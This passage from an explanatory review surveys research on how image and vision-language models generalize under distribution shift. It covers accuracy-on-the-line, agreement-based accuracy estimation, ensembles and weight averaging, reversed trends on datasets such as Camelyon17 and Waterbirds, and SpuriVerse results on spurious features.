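$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{ood}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_t) + b,$$

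where $\text{Acc}_t$ and $\text{Acc}_{\text{ood}}$ are a model's accuracies on $D_t$ and $D_{\text{ood}}$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, a model with 90% accuracy in training conditions would have 78.3% after the shift. Raising the first figure to 95% would raise the second to 87.4%.

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), Wenzel and colleagues looked for this pattern by fine-tuning more than 31,000 networks and using 172 pairs of training and test datasets. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues describe four patterns in those results and add a fifth that Wenzel and colleagues did not observe.

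| Pattern across models | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both accuracies rise together | The shift is mild |
| Similar training accuracy, varied test accuracy | Training data leave the predictor undetermined |
| Low test accuracy for every model | The shift is too severe for anything to transfer |
| No clear trend | Undetermined predictor on a harder task |
| Test accuracy falls as training accuracy rises | A feature helps in training and misleads in the test |

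Fitting a line that relates models' accuracy on the original distribution to their accuracy on the shifted one normally requires labels from the shifted distribution. When accuracies follow such a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree tend to follow a line with the same slope and intercept, a pattern called agreement on the line. Measuring agreement requires only unlabelled inputs, so a developer can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate accuracy on the shifted distribution.

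*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this works for large pretrained models after light fine-tuning. Copies fine-tuned from the same weights may make the same mistakes, which would keep their agreement too high. The result depended on how the copies differed. The table gives the average percentage error of the estimated performance for an image task and two language tasks.

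| Difference between copies | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Questions about Amazon reviews | Relations between sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights in the last layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 11.7% |
| Order of the training data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 15.4% |
| Subset of the training data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 15.5% |

Only random last layers reliably brought the two lines together. The method uses disagreement to estimate accuracy and does not train the models to disagree. It also needs models that make different errors. On Shah and colleagues' images of digits and vehicles, all the networks used the digit. If the vehicle determined the test label, the networks would probably still agree on nearly every image, and the accuracy estimate would be far too high.

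### Whether diverse ensembles beat the line

Averaging the predictions of several networks often improves accuracy under a shift, and many researchers attribute this to diversity among the networks. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether the improvement exceeds what the line for single models predicts. They collected 137 networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, then added ensembles of four networks that differed only in their random seeds. The test data included newly collected photographs of the same classes and artificially corrupted images.

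The ensembles lay on almost the same line as the single networks, with coefficients that differed by at most 1%. Ensembles of different architectures were not above it either. Ensembles were more accurate than their members after a shift, but only by about as much as expected from their higher accuracy on ordinary images.

Diversity improves an ensemble relative to its average member. For the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the predicted probabilities, the improvement exactly equals the variance of the members' predictions. If two classifiers give the correct one of two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.7, which scores 0.18. The improvement of 0.08 equals the variance of the two predictions, summed over both labels.

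Abe and colleagues found that a larger network can provide much the same improvement as an ensemble. One wider network and an ensemble of four ResNet-18s had nearly identical Brier scores on CIFAR-10, and they improved on a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test images and 0.76 on newly collected ones.

Diversity was also a poorer warning sign than expected. Ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images, but only because each member was also less certain about them. On images where single networks were equally uncertain, ensemble members disagreed about as much with a shift as without one. This does not rule out the benefit that Pagliardini and colleagues reported for D-BAT, which trains networks to disagree, because Abe and colleagues did not train theirs to do so.

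In a later paper, *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), Abe and colleagues did encourage networks to differ. This could help ensembles of small networks but tended to harm ensembles of large ones. A plausible reason is that large networks are already right on most inputs, so a member that gives a different answer on those inputs must be wrong. The finding concerns averaged predictions, not methods that later select one predictor.

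*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, by Ramé and colleagues (2022), helps to explain when averaging works. The method fine-tunes several networks from the same pretrained weights with different settings, then averages their weights to get one network. If the weights are close enough, this behaves much like averaging the networks' outputs. For $M$ similar models, the expected squared error of averaged outputs, leaving out noise in the labels, is

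$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{M} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{M}\Big)\,\text{covariance}.$$

The bias is the error that the models share on average, and the covariance measures how much their remaining errors vary together. With a variance of 0.08 and a covariance of 0.02, averaging four models reduces the combined contribution of the variance and covariance terms from 0.08 to 0.035. Averaging more diverse models reduces the error further because their covariance is lower, but it doesn't change the bias.

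Ramé and colleagues argue that variance grows when the inputs change in appearance, for example from photographs to sketches. Their method improved results on DomainBed, where most shifts are of this kind. It does not solve shifts in correlation, such as those in the coloured digits. If every network labels animals by their background and the backgrounds are then swapped, the resulting error is mostly bias, which averaging does not remove, however many networks there are.

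### Datasets where the relation reverses

Teney, Oh and colleagues found that disagreement training can reveal models that ordinary comparisons miss. They took ten networks that the developers of the Camelyon17 tumour dataset had trained from different seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each. Retraining in the ordinary way, with ten further seeds and one to ten passes through the data, gave 1,000 models. Retraining with the gradient penalty from *Evading the Simplicity Bias* gave another 24,000, with a much wider range of accuracies.

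For many of the ten networks, accuracy on the new hospital first rose with accuracy on the original hospitals and then fell, so the best model on the new hospital was not the best on the original ones. This decline was small in ordinary models trained for longer, but was obvious in the diverse models.

The drug example from causal theory follows the same pattern. With the worse meter, a small weight on the reading lowers the error but a larger one raises it, so a developer who looks only at the original hospital will choose too large a weight.

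Teney and colleagues also showed that pooling results from different networks can hide this decline. When they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes through the data and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical line, as Wenzel and colleagues had found. The large differences between networks obscured the smaller trend within each. Four of five further datasets, tested without the gradient penalty, also showed a falling trend to some extent. One of the four was Waterbirds, where choosing when to stop training by accuracy on the training distribution missed models that did better in the test.

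Two later papers question how much researchers can learn about spurious features from the usual rising line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the line is an artefact of the datasets. Many of these datasets lack the harmful changes in correlation that researchers use them to study, so ERM can perform best without being robust to such changes.

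Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that models with higher accuracy in training conditions can do better on some of a dataset's test images and worse on others. If a new model raises accuracy from 70% to 90% on 60% of the test images but lowers it from 60% to 50% on the rest, overall accuracy rises from 66% to 74%, which hides the decline. Their method, OODSelect, searches for subsets of the test images on which higher accuracy in training conditions goes with lower test accuracy. It found such subsets in widely used datasets, and some contained more than half of the test images.

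A search through many images could find some reversed trends by chance, but Salaudeen and colleagues report that the subsets are semantically coherent, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The overall trend on the same datasets is often positive, so a typical user may not face the harmful shift. How serious the problem is depends on the user's images. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* quotes Salaudeen as objecting to the assumption that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

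### Vision-language models

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, learn from far more varied data than a Waterbirds classifier. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these models still rely on spurious features. For example, a model might answer that a person with ski poles is skiing when the person is walking.

Yang and colleagues started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out errors that a spurious feature seemed to explain. For each remaining question, an image generator made ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it. Yang and colleagues kept a question if at least one of three models was 30 or more percentage points less accurate on the images with the feature. This left 124 questions, each about a different spurious correlation.

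The table gives the results for eight of the 15 models. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same sources.

| Model | Original questions with a spurious feature | Generated images with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90B | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
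| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model did better than random guessing on the original questions. These scores exaggerate how often the models fail, especially GPT-4o, because Yang and colleagues selected questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. But the other models' low scores show that they share many of GPT-4o's errors, even though different companies developed them. All 15 models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not describe current systems.

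In a separate set of runs, a prompt to identify possible spurious features before answering raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning helped more. Yang and colleagues trained two models on some of the correlations and tested them on others. The next table gives accuracy on held-out original questions and on ordinary ones.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 11B: spurious feature | Llama 11B: ordinary | Qwen 7B: spurious feature | Qwen 7B: ordinary |
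|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original questions | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with the feature | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene, and that some of their earlier accuracy on ordinary questions had come from shortcuts. A simpler possibility is that the models learned to avoid tempting answers, because the most tempting answer is usually wrong in the generated examples. This could also make them worse on ordinary questions, where the tempting answer is often right. Testing the fine-tuned models on the matching images without the spurious feature would help distinguish these explanations.

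### Architecture, data and scale

Comparing finished models rarely shows why one performs better than another under a shift. The commercial models in SpuriVerse may differ in architecture, size, pretraining data and later training. The two Llama models are more closely matched, and the larger one answered only eight fewer of the 124 original questions correctly. In the Qwen family, the larger model answered five more correctly, so the results do not establish an effect of size in either direction.

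Pretraining data can also determine which line a model follows. Saxena and colleagues report that earlier work found that image models with different pretraining collections can differ in accuracy after a shift, even if they are equally accurate before it. In their own tests, language models with different pretraining collections mostly followed the same line. Neither result shows the effect of changing the collection while keeping the architecture and amount of training fixed.

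A strong trend across models may not hold for changes to one model, as with the ten Camelyon17 networks. To separate the effects of architecture, data and scale, researchers need to compare networks that differ in only one of these, as Benoit and colleagues did with an MLP and a ResNet18. For the largest models, each such comparison would require repeating an expensive pretraining run.
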